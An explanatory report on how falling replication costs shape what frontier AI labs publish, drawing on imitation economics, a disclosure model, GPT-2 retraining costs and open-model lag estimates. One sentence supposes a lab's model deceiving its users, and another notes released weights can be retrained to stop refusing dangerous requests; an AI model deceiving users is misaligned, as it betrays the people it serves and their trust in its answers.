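# How falling replication costs affect what frontier AI labs publish: model weights, methods and safety research

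## What a lab can share, how rivals copy it, and what economists know about imitation

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training such a model is expensive, and the lab spends nearly all of the money before the first customer pays. After training, the lab has to decide how much to share. It can sell the model's answers and keep the rest private, publish some of what it learned, or post the model itself online for anyone to download.

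The *replication cost* of a model is what another developer must spend to reach the same capability, and the *imitation lag* is the time between the model's release and the first rival model that matches it. Both have fallen for language models since 2019. These declines could make labs more or less open. A secret is worth less if rivals will work it out within months, but cheap copying also makes helping a rival more damaging, because a published method matters more to a company that can afford to use it.

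Economists were collecting evidence on imitation long before anyone trained a large language model, mostly from makers of chemicals, drugs and electronics. Their results need some adapting to AI, so this section starts with what a lab can disclose and how a rival would copy it.

### Weights, methods and safety research

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word fragment that could come next. Its *weights* are the numbers inside that function, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model, train it further for a new purpose, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Releasing weights is permanent in practice because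 the lab cannot delete other people's copies.

A lab's *methods* are how it produced the weights: the architecture (how the function is laid out), the data recipe and the training procedure. Someone who downloads the weights can read off the architecture, because nobody can run the model without it, but the files contain no list of the training texts and no record of the experiments that failed. A rival with a complete description of the methods still has to buy the computing power, assemble the data and run the training to get a working model. A lab can also publish part of its methods much more easily than part of its weights. For example, it can describe its architecture over ten pages and give the data recipe one sentence.

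*Safety research* is work on making models behave as intended and on testing them for danger, including the evaluations and the tools for running them. Examples include a set of questions that measures how much a model would help somebody make a pathogen, and a report that a model misbehaves when its instructions conflict. Safety research overlaps with methods. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it less likely to insult or endanger the user, and also makes it a much better product, so a paper on how to do it belongs partly to each category.

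Paid access belongs to none of these categories, because a customer who uses a chat app or an API (an interface that lets software send text to the model and get text back) receives only outputs. But those outputs carry information about the model that produced them, which gives rivals one way to catch up.

### Four ways to catch up

The simplest way to copy a model is independent retraining. A rival collects text, buys or rents chips, trains a base model to predict the text, and then trains it further on examples and tasks until it is useful. The cost falls as chips get cheaper and training techniques improve, and the leader cannot stop either trend. The rival also knows that the result is achievable, which the leader did not know when it began.

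*Distillation* means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A rival with paid access writes or collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to produce the rest. If the teacher displays its *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers, the rival gets worked solutions as well as final results. For mathematics or programming, the worked solutions are far more useful.

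The mathematics shows why text alone is enough. Suppose that at some point in a passage the teacher gives each possible word fragment *v* a probability *p*(*v*), and the student gives it *q*(*v*). With full sight of the teacher's probabilities, the rival would adjust the student's weights to lower

−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

added up over every position in the text. That sum is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so training pushes the student towards the teacher's behaviour. A paying customer usually sees only the fragment *y* that the teacher picked, so the rival lowers −log *q*(*y*) instead. If the teacher picks fragments according to its own probabilities, the average of this second quantity is exactly the first. The text-only version has the same target with more noise, and the rival makes up for the noise by buying more text.

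Buying a model's answers to train another model can be cheap. In a hypothetical example, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $20,000. The student model still needs a decent base model to start from, which distillation does not supply. Distillation does save much of the trial and error of the later training stages, and the expense of paying people to write good answers. The student learns only what the prompts draw out. To prevent distillation, a lab can hide its model's reasoning traces, cap how much one customer buys and forbid the practice in its terms of service. The 2026 accusations concern rivals who allegedly got around such measures.

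Hiring is a slower and less visible way to copy a rival. The people who trained a model know which experiments failed and which tricks were left out of the papers, and they can change employers. Information also leaks, and in the extreme case someone steals the weights, which gives the thief what a release would give everyone.

Downloading released weights is the fastest way to copy a model. On the day of release, a rival can have a model equal to the leader's and pay only for the hardware to run it. The rival can sell access to the model, build on it, or train another model on its outputs, with every output probability visible and no fee per answer, although the licence may forbid some of these uses.

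Most of these routes have older counterparts, which an earlier survey ranked. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of American manufacturing. Managers rated what was typical of their industry, rather than of one firm, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Independent research scored highest as a way of learning about a rival's new product, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the rival's research staff scored 4.08, and reading publications or attending technical meetings scored 4.07.

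Of the routes in the survey, distillation is closest to reverse engineering, since the rival works back from the finished product. Reverse engineering was also the only route that worked markedly better on products than on processes, for which it scored 4.07. Independent research scored high, and one manager who tried out the questionnaire did not see it as wasted duplication, because finding out what a competitor had done also helped a firm's own research in areas where it was not imitating anybody. A company that retrains a model from scratch similarly gains a research team along with the copy.

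### How fast knowledge leaks, and what copying costs

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the standard account of why knowledge leaks. Information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to pass on, so the first buyer can reproduce it and destroy the seller's monopoly. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they know it, and by then they have it for free. Patents and contracts only partly help, because using information in production reveals some of it and staff move between firms.

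Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal. But a second inventor who hears of the result may start testing chemically related metals, and no workable patent law would make that inventor pay for the hint. A lab gives its rivals the same kind of hint as soon as it demonstrates a new ability in a model.

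An AI lab can partly avoid Arrow's problem with buyers by letting customers try the model's answers, and so judge their worth, without telling them how the model works. Distillation makes this less effective, because rivals can train their own models on a large enough set of answers.

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of imitation costs in 1981, using firms' data on 48 product innovations in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984) summarised the results in *R&D and Innovation*. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. Both figures varied widely, partly depending on how much of the original cost had gone on research. Rivals imitated about 60 percent of the patented products within four years, and for 23 of the 33 patented products with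 an estimate, the patent raised the cost of imitation by less than a fifth.

Two of Mansfield's definitions matter when applying his results to AI. He counted all costs up to market launch, including plant, equipment and the start of marketing, so the 65 percent covers more than the cost of acquiring the knowledge. He measured "imitation time" from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product went on sale. The imitation lag defined above runs from the leader's release, so it is longer than Mansfield's measure if the rival starts after the release and shorter if the rival starts before it.

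In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew its detailed nature and workings within about a year. Competitors therefore tend to hear of a project before its launch if it takes more than 18 months to develop, and can often start early on their own version.

Citation records suggest that building on a technology takes longer than learning about it. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan measured the most common delay between a scientific paper and the papers citing it. Published science spread faster than technology, with a delay of 3.3 years between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies.

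The managers in the 1987 survey gave estimates broadly in line with Mansfield's. In 58 of 127 lines of business, the median manager put the cost of duplicating a major unpatented new product at 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's research cost, and in another 40 lines at 76 to 100 percent. The estimated time to duplicate it was one to three years in 89 of 129 lines. For a typical, less important product, the most common answer was six months to a year. The agreement between the studies gives the estimates some support, since one collected data on particular products and the other collected opinions about whole industries. However, managers within the same industry disagreed so much about cost that differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

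Complexity also raised the cost of copying. In a few industries, such as guided missiles and food machinery, Levin and colleagues found that copying was very expensive even though patents were weak. They attributed this to products too complex to take apart cheaply. A trained model is also very complex, and studying its weights does not reveal how to make another. But a rival who has the weights can just copy the file, whereas an industrial imitator had to build a factory even with full knowledge of the product. This is the main reason to treat the old figures as a guide to the cost of retraining a model, not the cost of copying one whose weights have been released.

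### What keeps an innovator ahead

If rivals can copy most things for two-thirds of the price, the incentive to innovate depends on *appropriability*, meaning how far an innovator can keep the profit from an innovation. In the 1987 survey, managers rated six ways of keeping that profit, again from 1 to 7.

| Way of protecting an innovation | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
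| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to secure royalty income | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Drugs were the only heavily sampled industry in which most managers rated product patents above every other method. In computers, product patents scored 3.4. The complaint managers rated most serious was that competitors legally "invent around" patents.

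Secrecy ranks below patents in the product column and above them in the process column, and the explanation that Levin and colleagues gave fits AI fairly well. A firm wants to sell a new product widely, which lets competitors inspect it, but it can keep a new process inside the factory. For an AI lab, the model's behaviour is the product and the methods are the process. Selling answers through an API gives customers access to the model's behaviour while the lab keeps its methods private.

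Chemical companies drew a similar distinction between products and processes when they took technology abroad. Mansfield asked major American firms how they expected to exploit their research projects overseas in the first five years. The seven chemical firms expected to transfer 72 percent of entirely new products to foreign subsidiaries, but only 17 percent of entirely new processes. For the other 83 percent of processes, they meant to export the goods and keep the know-how in America. Managers said it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process than a product.

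Shorter imitation lags most directly weaken lead time as a way to profit from an innovation, while sales and service survive. David Teece built a theory on that observation in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986). He argued that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to whoever owns the *complementary assets*, meaning the other things needed to make money from the innovation, such as factories, distribution, customers and after-sales support. How easy imitation is depends on the law and on whether the knowledge can be written down or is tacit, passing on only by demonstration. Good protection, as for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, gives the innovator time to acquire the missing assets. If protection is almost impossible, as for the simplex algorithm (a mathematical procedure for finding the best allocation of resources), the innovator has to own those assets already or lose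 out.

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of Teece's article, uses the CAT scanner as its main example. A researcher at the British firm EMI worked out how to produce cross-sectional images of the body, which Teece ranks as the greatest advance in radiology since x-rays. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, but it lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while late entrants kept making money from the machines. IBM's 1981 personal computer is the opposite case, since it took over the market although nothing in it was technically advanced.

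These stories were picked to illustrate a theory, and a critic could pick others. The survey gives the theory some independent support, since sales and service efforts scored highest for new products. In AI, the complementary assets include computing power, a cloud business, existing users and a sales force. A company that earns its money from these can give a model away and still profit from people using it, which was part of Meta's case for free weights in 2023 and 2024. A company that sells little besides access to its model has much more to lose by giving it away.

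Teece also described a partly open arrangement in petrochemicals. Developers license their processes to other firms, but the processes need catalysts, and licensees cannot work out how to make a catalyst by analysing one. They therefore depend on the developer for supplies, and a licensee that breaks the contract may have to close its plant. A customer who has built a business on a lab's API depends on the lab in much the same way.

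### Publishing some of it

Owning complementary assets explains how a firm can survive disclosure, but not why it would want to disclose anything. The best early evidence on firms' reasons for disclosing comes from software.

Embedded Linux refers to the versions of Linux that run inside devices such as routers and machine controllers. Commercial firms, many of which compete with one another, write most of its public code. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (Henkel, 2006) found, from 268 responses to an online survey, that firms published about half of the code they had developed and protected the rest by various means. Selective revealing means that a firm splits its work into parts and decides separately whether to publish each one.

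*Munich/MIT Survey* (Henkel and Tins, 2004), the descriptive report on the same survey, found that specialist software firms revealed 57.5 percent of potentially useful code on average, and hardware makers, which make devices and components, revealed 45.5 percent. The median hardware maker revealed only 31.5 percent, so a minority of very open firms raises the average. The code that firms revealed was mostly not their most valuable code. Some 70 percent of software firms and 53 percent of hardware makers called it generic, meaning that many other companies could use it. Firms also expected to benefit from sharing. About 60 percent of each group agreed that outside developers fix bugs and share the fixes, and 60 percent of software firms agreed that good code improves their technical reputation. But 38 percent of hardware makers rated the loss of competitive advantage to other companies a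 very important reason for secrecy.

The respondents chose to take part after seeing links on Linux websites and mailing lists, so people who like open source are probably over-represented. The most common reason for revealing code, which about 65 percent of firms in each group agreed with, was that the GPL requires it. The GPL, Linux's licence, obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to supply the source code. Henkel describes the contributions as voluntary, and the ways firms delayed or avoided publication suggest that they had some choice, but some of the openness was a legal obligation. AI labs have no general licence of this sort pushing them to share.

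*Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examines what happens when rivals make good use of what a firm publishes. It covers 800,000 scientific publications by American listed companies between 1980 and 2015, with 3,807 manufacturing firms in the final sample. The paper counts a citation to a firm's scientific paper as internal use if it appears in the firm's own patent, and as a "spillout" if it appears in a rival's.

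Their model has two firms competing in one market, and only the first does research. Its research *r*₀ makes its own inventions cheaper to produce and also makes the rival's inventions cheaper. The first firm does research up to the point where

(∂Π₀/∂*d*₁)(∂*d*₁/∂*r*₀) − *d*₀ (∂φ/∂*r*₀) − γ = 0.

Here Π₀ is the first firm's profit in the market, *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the two firms' amounts of invention, φ is the first firm's cost per unit of invention, and γ is the price of research. The first term is the change in the firm's profit when its research leads the rival to invent more, and it is normally negative. The second term is the firm's saving on its own inventions, which is positive because research lowers φ. When the rival uses more of the research, the first term becomes more negative, and in the simplest version of the model the firm then does less research. If the two firms also react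 to each other's inventions, the firm's research can rise or fall, so data are needed to determine which happens.

Arora and colleagues found that firms published more when their own patents used their science and less when rivals' patents did. The stock market also valued a firm's science less when rivals used it. These patterns held after allowing for fixed differences between firms. Arora and colleagues also tried using tax credits that affected rivals' patenting to isolate the effect of rivals' use, but they do not claim to have shown causation. Use by rivals has grown relative to firms' use of their own science. *The risk of research* (2021), the American Economic Association's note on the published article, reports that patents cited a firm's own science and its rivals' science about equally in 1990, and that rival citations were twice as likely by 2015. In the published article, Arora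 and colleagues expect firms that become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science to shift spending away from research.

This result does not fully answer the AI question, because a firm that publishes fewer papers may be doing less science, or doing the same science and keeping more of it secret. The difference may not matter much for a steelmaker. But frontier labs have plainly continued to do research, so for AI the possibility to watch is greater secrecy.

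### A rule for when disclosure pays

None of these studies examines how a company decides whether to release a particular item at a particular time. The rule below is a crude model of that decision. It is this report's own simplification, intended to show the arithmetic, and isn't meant to describe a formula that labs use.

Let *m* be the extra profit per month that a lab earns from being ahead, compared with being level with its nearest rival. Let *L*₀ be the imitation lag in months if the lab discloses nothing, and *L*₁ the lag if it discloses. Let *B* be everything the lab gains from disclosure itself: easier hiring, reputation, improvements by outsiders, more sales of complementary products. A silent lab earns *m* × *L*₀ from its lead. A lab that discloses earns *B* + *m* × *L*₁. So it should disclose if

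***B* > *m* × (*L*₀ − *L*₁).**

The right-hand side is the number of months of lead that disclosure gives away, times *m*, the value of a month. That value is a difference in profit. Arrow made the same point about the incentive to invent. A monopolist that already earns a profit *P* and would earn *P*′ after an invention gains only *P*′ − *P*, whereas an inventor facing a competitive industry can collect all of *P*′ if the invention cuts costs far enough. What a firm already earns therefore affects what it stands to gain or lose. A lab with few customers at the frontier has a small *m*, so it loses little by disclosing.

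Now some invented figures. Say disclosure is worth *B* = $300 million.

| What the lab might disclose | *m* ($m a month) | *L*₀ (months) | *L*₁ (months) | Cost of disclosure ($m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, slow rivals | 50 | 12 | 0 | 600 | Keep |
| Weights, fast rivals | 50 | 4 | 0 | 200 | Release |
| A method, slow rivals | 50 | 12 | 3 | 450 | Keep |
| Weights, fast rivals, larger profits | 200 | 4 | 0 | 800 | Keep |

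For weights, *L*₁ is about zero, because a rival can download the model the same day. Publishing them therefore gives up the whole lead, and is worthwhile only if *L*₀ is less than *B*/*m*. That threshold is six months when a month of lead is worth $50 million, and six weeks when it is worth $200 million.

When the time rivals need to match a model shrinks regardless of what the lab does, the lab has more reason to be open. If chips get cheaper and rivals improve until they would match the model in four months anyway, secrecy protects only a four-month lead. Once rivals have matched a model, releasing its weights gives away no lead.

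A lab has more reason to keep a method secret if cheaper computing shortens the time rivals need to copy it after publication but not the time they need without publication. Suppose training runs are expensive, and rivals would need nine months to use a published method and twelve months without publication. Publishing shortens the lab's lead by three months, a loss of $150 million, and the lab publishes. If cheaper computing then cuts the nine months to three, publishing shortens the lead by nine months, a loss of $450 million, and the lab keeps the method secret. But cheaper computing usually shortens the lag without publication too. If that lag also fell, from twelve months to six, the loss would be $150 million again. The effect on publication therefore depends on which lag falls by more months, and a general statement that replication is getting cheaper is not enough to determine that.

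Growing profit at the frontier can outweigh both. In the last row of the table, rivals are as fast as in the second row, and the lab keeps its weights private because each month of lead earns it four times as much.

The same inequality applies to reasoning traces. Showing them to customers is a small disclosure that earns some trust but lets rivals reduce the lab's lead through distillation. Cheap replication could therefore give a single lab good reason both to publish last year's weights and to hide this year's traces.

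The rule's weakest point is that it holds *B* fixed. The benefits of release depend on what else is available, and the same rivals who shorten the lag may be giving their own models away. If several comparable models are already free, another one attracts fewer developers and less praise. If *B* falls to $150 million in the second row, the lab keeps the weights private even though the lag is only four months. Rivals who catch up therefore put less pressure on a lab to release than the lag alone suggests if they release their own models, and more if they sell access and openness would set the lab apart from them.

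A lab also has to guess *L*₀ in advance, and it cannot take weights back if it guesses wrong. Legal liability and fear of misuse reduce *B*, and either can be large enough on its own to decide against publishing. Outsiders can roughly estimate the lags, but they mostly have to guess at *B* and *m*, and suitable guesses can make the rule fit almost any past decision. A better test is whether labs changed what they released when the lag changed or when something else did.

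Safety research differs on both sides of the inequality. A test for whether a model helps with pathogens does little for a rival's capability, so *L*₁ is close to *L*₀ and the lab gives up almost none of its lead by publishing it. The lab also benefits if publishing makes a rival's accident less likely, because an accident could bring tighter rules for the whole industry and make customers stop trusting any AI product. If *h* is the lab's loss from such an accident and *q* is how much the rival's use of the published work lowers its chance, then *B* includes *q* × *h*. With an invented loss of $4 billion and a cut of one percentage point, that is $40 million. A rival's adoption of the work is therefore a gain for the lab, whereas it is a loss when the lab releases weights. The lab gets this gain only if rivals use what it publishes, which gives it reason to publish usable tools as well as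 results.

Arrow's warning about basic research still holds, because *h* counts only the lab's own loss from an accident, not the harm to everyone else. A lab weighing *q* × *h* will do and publish less safety work than would be good for the public.

The calculation also fails when safety work overlaps with methods. Suppose a training technique makes models safer and also saves a rival two months. At $50 million a month, publishing it costs the lab $100 million, and at $200 million a month it costs $400 million, while the gain from safer rivals stays at $40 million. As each month becomes worth more, a smaller overlap is enough to keep the technique private. Some findings that give rivals no capability also go unpublished for reasons unrelated to replication cost, because a report that a lab's own product deceives its users can frighten off customers.

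## How fast the cost of matching a model has fallen, 2019–2026

Matching a fixed level of capability, such as that of a 2019 model, has become far cheaper, but matching the best current model has become more expensive because the leading labs keep raising their spending. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million to about $800 million in five years.

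Estimates of training computation have also risen, though unevenly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and training xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) took 5.0 × 10²⁶, 24 times as many. But its guess for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4, is only 6.6 × 10²⁵, even though GPT-5 scores higher than Grok 4. Epoch labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures speculative.

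### Retraining GPT-2

The longest record of the cost of matching a single model is for GPT-2, the language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in 2019. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy calculates that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at a rental price of $8 an hour each. He took the details from a Reddit thread of the time and a model card, so the figure is an estimate of the cloud price and may differ from what OpenAI paid.

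| Run | Hardware and time | Cost | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 TPU v3 chips, 168 hours | $43,000 | (the original) |
| Karpathy's llm.c, July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 | GPT-2's size, and its accuracy on one test |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 3.04 hours | $73 | GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests |
| nanochat, March 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 2.02 hours | $48 | The same |
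| nanochat, a later record | 8 H100 chips, 1.65 hours | about $40 | The same |

For the 2024 run, Karpathy trained a model of GPT-2's full size and warned that the evaluations were not comprehensive, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending for a short passage. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, an analysis of small training runs, notes that Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens (word fragments) of filtered educational web text, against perhaps 100 billion for the original. It adds that this filtered text may resemble HellaSwag more closely than OpenAI's did, in which case some of the saving would disappear on another test.

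The 2026 runs, from Karpathy's nanochat project, aim only to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, rather than to rebuild GPT-2. They use a different architecture, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and different data. The January model scored 0.2585. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the project, an entry to its public leaderboard must beat GPT-2's score in less time than the current record, with changes that also work for models of other sizes. Entrants also report how well their model predicts unseen text, because CORE is noisy. The recorded time excludes evaluation. A run at the record time of 1.65 hours, reported in Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT*, costs about $40 at the project's rate of $24 an hour.

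Much of the improvement came from published work. Karpathy took most of the changes from another open project, modded-nanogpt. Switching to ClimbMix, a dataset that Nvidia had released, cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours between February and March 2026. A copier who knew to use that dataset could therefore save about a quarter of the training time.

By a rough calculation, the 600-fold saving between 2019 and January 2026 came from using about 22 times fewer operations and paying about 13 times less for each. Together these give a factor of nearly 290, which leaves a factor of two for software that keeps the chips busier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so the 2019 model, with 1.56 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, needed about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The January run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹. A TPU v3 could do at most 420 trillion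 operations a second for $8 an hour, and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion for about $3. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* splits the fall between 2019 and 2024 similarly, into factors of 10 for hardware, 3 for fewer operations and a little over 2 for the rest. The paper's estimates of prices and token counts could be wrong by a factor of four, so the rest might be zero.

A 600-fold fall over seven years is a 2.5-fold fall each year. That rate includes cheaper chips, which benefit everyone, and applies to a model that is tiny by current standards. The rate for methods alone is slower. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to reach a fixed prediction error with a model of fixed size on fixed data. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* combined the speedrun's records with earlier GPT-2 figures and estimated that the operations needed fell 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about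 2.2-fold after allowing for better data.

Each of these costs covers only one successful training run. They leave out the experiments from which Karpathy and other contributors learned what to run. Under Mansfield's definition, which counts everything up to launch, a replication cost would include those experiments. The omission is large at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that follow the leaders, still use much more computing power for experiments than for final runs.

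### How researchers estimate catch-up progress

GPT-2 is only one small model. Catch-up progress is an attempt to measure the same trend across many models. It is the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Because it counts operations, it leaves out the further savings from cheaper chips.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. This estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes gains from later stages, when developers train the model to follow instructions and to reason.

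A later analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 used a more direct method and found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. Its author collected each model's release date, Epoch's estimate of its training computation, and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. To measure progress at a score of, say, 40, the author went through the models in date order and kept each one that reached 40 with less computation than any model before it. The author then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the computation those models used:

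log₁₀ *F*(*t*) = *a* − *b t*.

Here *F* is the number of operations and *t* is time in years. If the slope is *b*, the requirement falls by a factor of 10 to the power *b* each year and halves every 3.6/*b* months. The author repeated this at 13 scores, six of which are in the table.

| Index score | Slope *b* | Fall per year | Models on the line | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 9× | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
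| 25 | 2.32 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 1.22 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 40 | 1.22 | 16× | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 2× | 2 | August to September 2025 |

Averaging the slopes, with more weight on scores where many models set the trend, gives 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, a 57-fold annual reduction. The median slope is 1.21, a 16-fold annual reduction. As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B after 7.5 months, with about a tenth of the computation. That pace equals a 40-fold annual reduction, though a company catching up with its own model already knows how that model was trained.

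No single yearly rate can describe a process that gives 2 at one score and 30,000 at another, which was an experienced commenter's main objection. At a score of 45, for example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach the score, using an enormous amount of computation, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth as much. The drop came from starting the line at a wasteful model, not from a tenfold improvement in methods in a week. OpenAI's o1 would have reached the score earlier and perhaps with less computation, but the author left it out because it has no reliable computation estimate.

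The commenter first suspected that two models known for brute force, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, accounted for the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted figure fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The complaint about the spread still applied, and there are also reasons to think the method overstates catch-up progress. Developers of later models have had more opportunity to tune them to these benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Later models also reason at length before they answer, which raises their scores but uses extra computation at the time of use that the method does not count.

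Errors in the data push the same way. The method selects the model with the lowest estimated computation at every step, so it also selects any model whose computation has been underestimated. Two wrong entries in Epoch's database produced a rate of 200 times a year in an early version, before the author corrected them. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times with a median of about 10, and called the method quite unreliable.

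The later analyst settled on a personal estimate of a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The commenter accepted that 3 was too low. Their exchange suggests a rate of around 10 to 20 if the benchmarks are taken at face value, and a lower rate for broader capability.

### What a year of progress is worth

The two ends of the interval from 2 to 200 would have very different consequences for a lab. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 29 September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 65.9 on the index. The table shows what it would take to match that model a year later at each rate. The dollar column uses the price from the January nanochat run, $1.70 per 10¹⁸ operations. A large run would cost more per operation, because it uses many more chips and loses time moving data between them.

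| Fall per year | Operations needed after one year | Rough rental cost | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (at release) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | $6.4 million | |
| 2× | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | $3.2 million | 12 months |
| 20× | 1.9 × 10²³ | $320,000 | 2.8 months |
| 200× | 1.9 × 10²² | $32,000 | 1.6 months |

If the cost of matching the model fell by a factor of 2 a year, only a funded company could afford to do it, but if it fell by a factor of 200, a university department with the data and the know-how could do it on one grant.

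The author and the commenter each forecast how many operations the cheapest model scoring 65 would need as of 29 September 2026. The author expected about 1.9 × 10²³, the middle row of the table. The commenter, who accepted the data without checking it, expected 3 × 10²³, with an 80 percent interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That forecast implies a 13-fold fall, with a range of roughly 4 to 63, so the two barely disagreed about this measurement.

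The forecast's date has passed, but it is unclear whether the forecast was correct. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which had reached version 4.1.1 by 1 September 2026, and a score of 65 on the 2025 version is not equivalent to 65 on the new one. Checking the forecast would require running the small models of 2026 on the 2025 tests and estimating how much computation each took to train.

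The same rates show what a rival pays to stay close behind the leader. Suppose the leader trains a model with *C* operations, catch-up progress is *r* times a year, and the rival matches the model after *L* years. The rival then needs about

*C* × *r*^(−*L*)

operations. With a lag of four months, *L* is one third. If *r* is 3, the rival needs 69 percent of the leader's computation, close to Mansfield's 65 percent for industrial products, and if *r* is 20 it needs 37 percent. These are approximate, since nobody has shown that the trend holds over periods as short as four months. But if the lag stays the same while the leader's spending grows 2.4 times a year, the rival's spending has to grow 2.4 times a year as well. Staying four months behind gets more expensive every year, even though each old model gets cheaper to match.

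### How far behind the open models are

Researchers can't see when a secret project catches up, so they mostly measure imitation lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through paid access. They take an open model's score and measure how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

Epoch does this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It treats every benchmark as having a difficulty and every model as having an ability, and it assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between them:

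score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Fitting all the results together lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided each has scores on at least four. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

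In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the state of the art by an average of three months, or about 7 points. By May 2026 the lag had grown slightly, to an average of four months and 8 points since January (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). A summary by Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points.

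Individual models in Epoch's data suggest that four months is on the low side. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5 reached 150. Both comparisons are imprecise. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148 to 159, which covers both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI more than eight months apart. The direction is clear enough, but a change in the average from three months to four is well within the noise.

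Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026 and describes it as resetting with every release cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* explains this pattern as a cycle in which a frontier lab pulls ahead with a new idea, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and other labs work out what it did and catch up, until the next idea comes along. On this view, a trend line through a lag measured right after a breakthrough and one measured a year later means little, because the two come from different points in the cycle.

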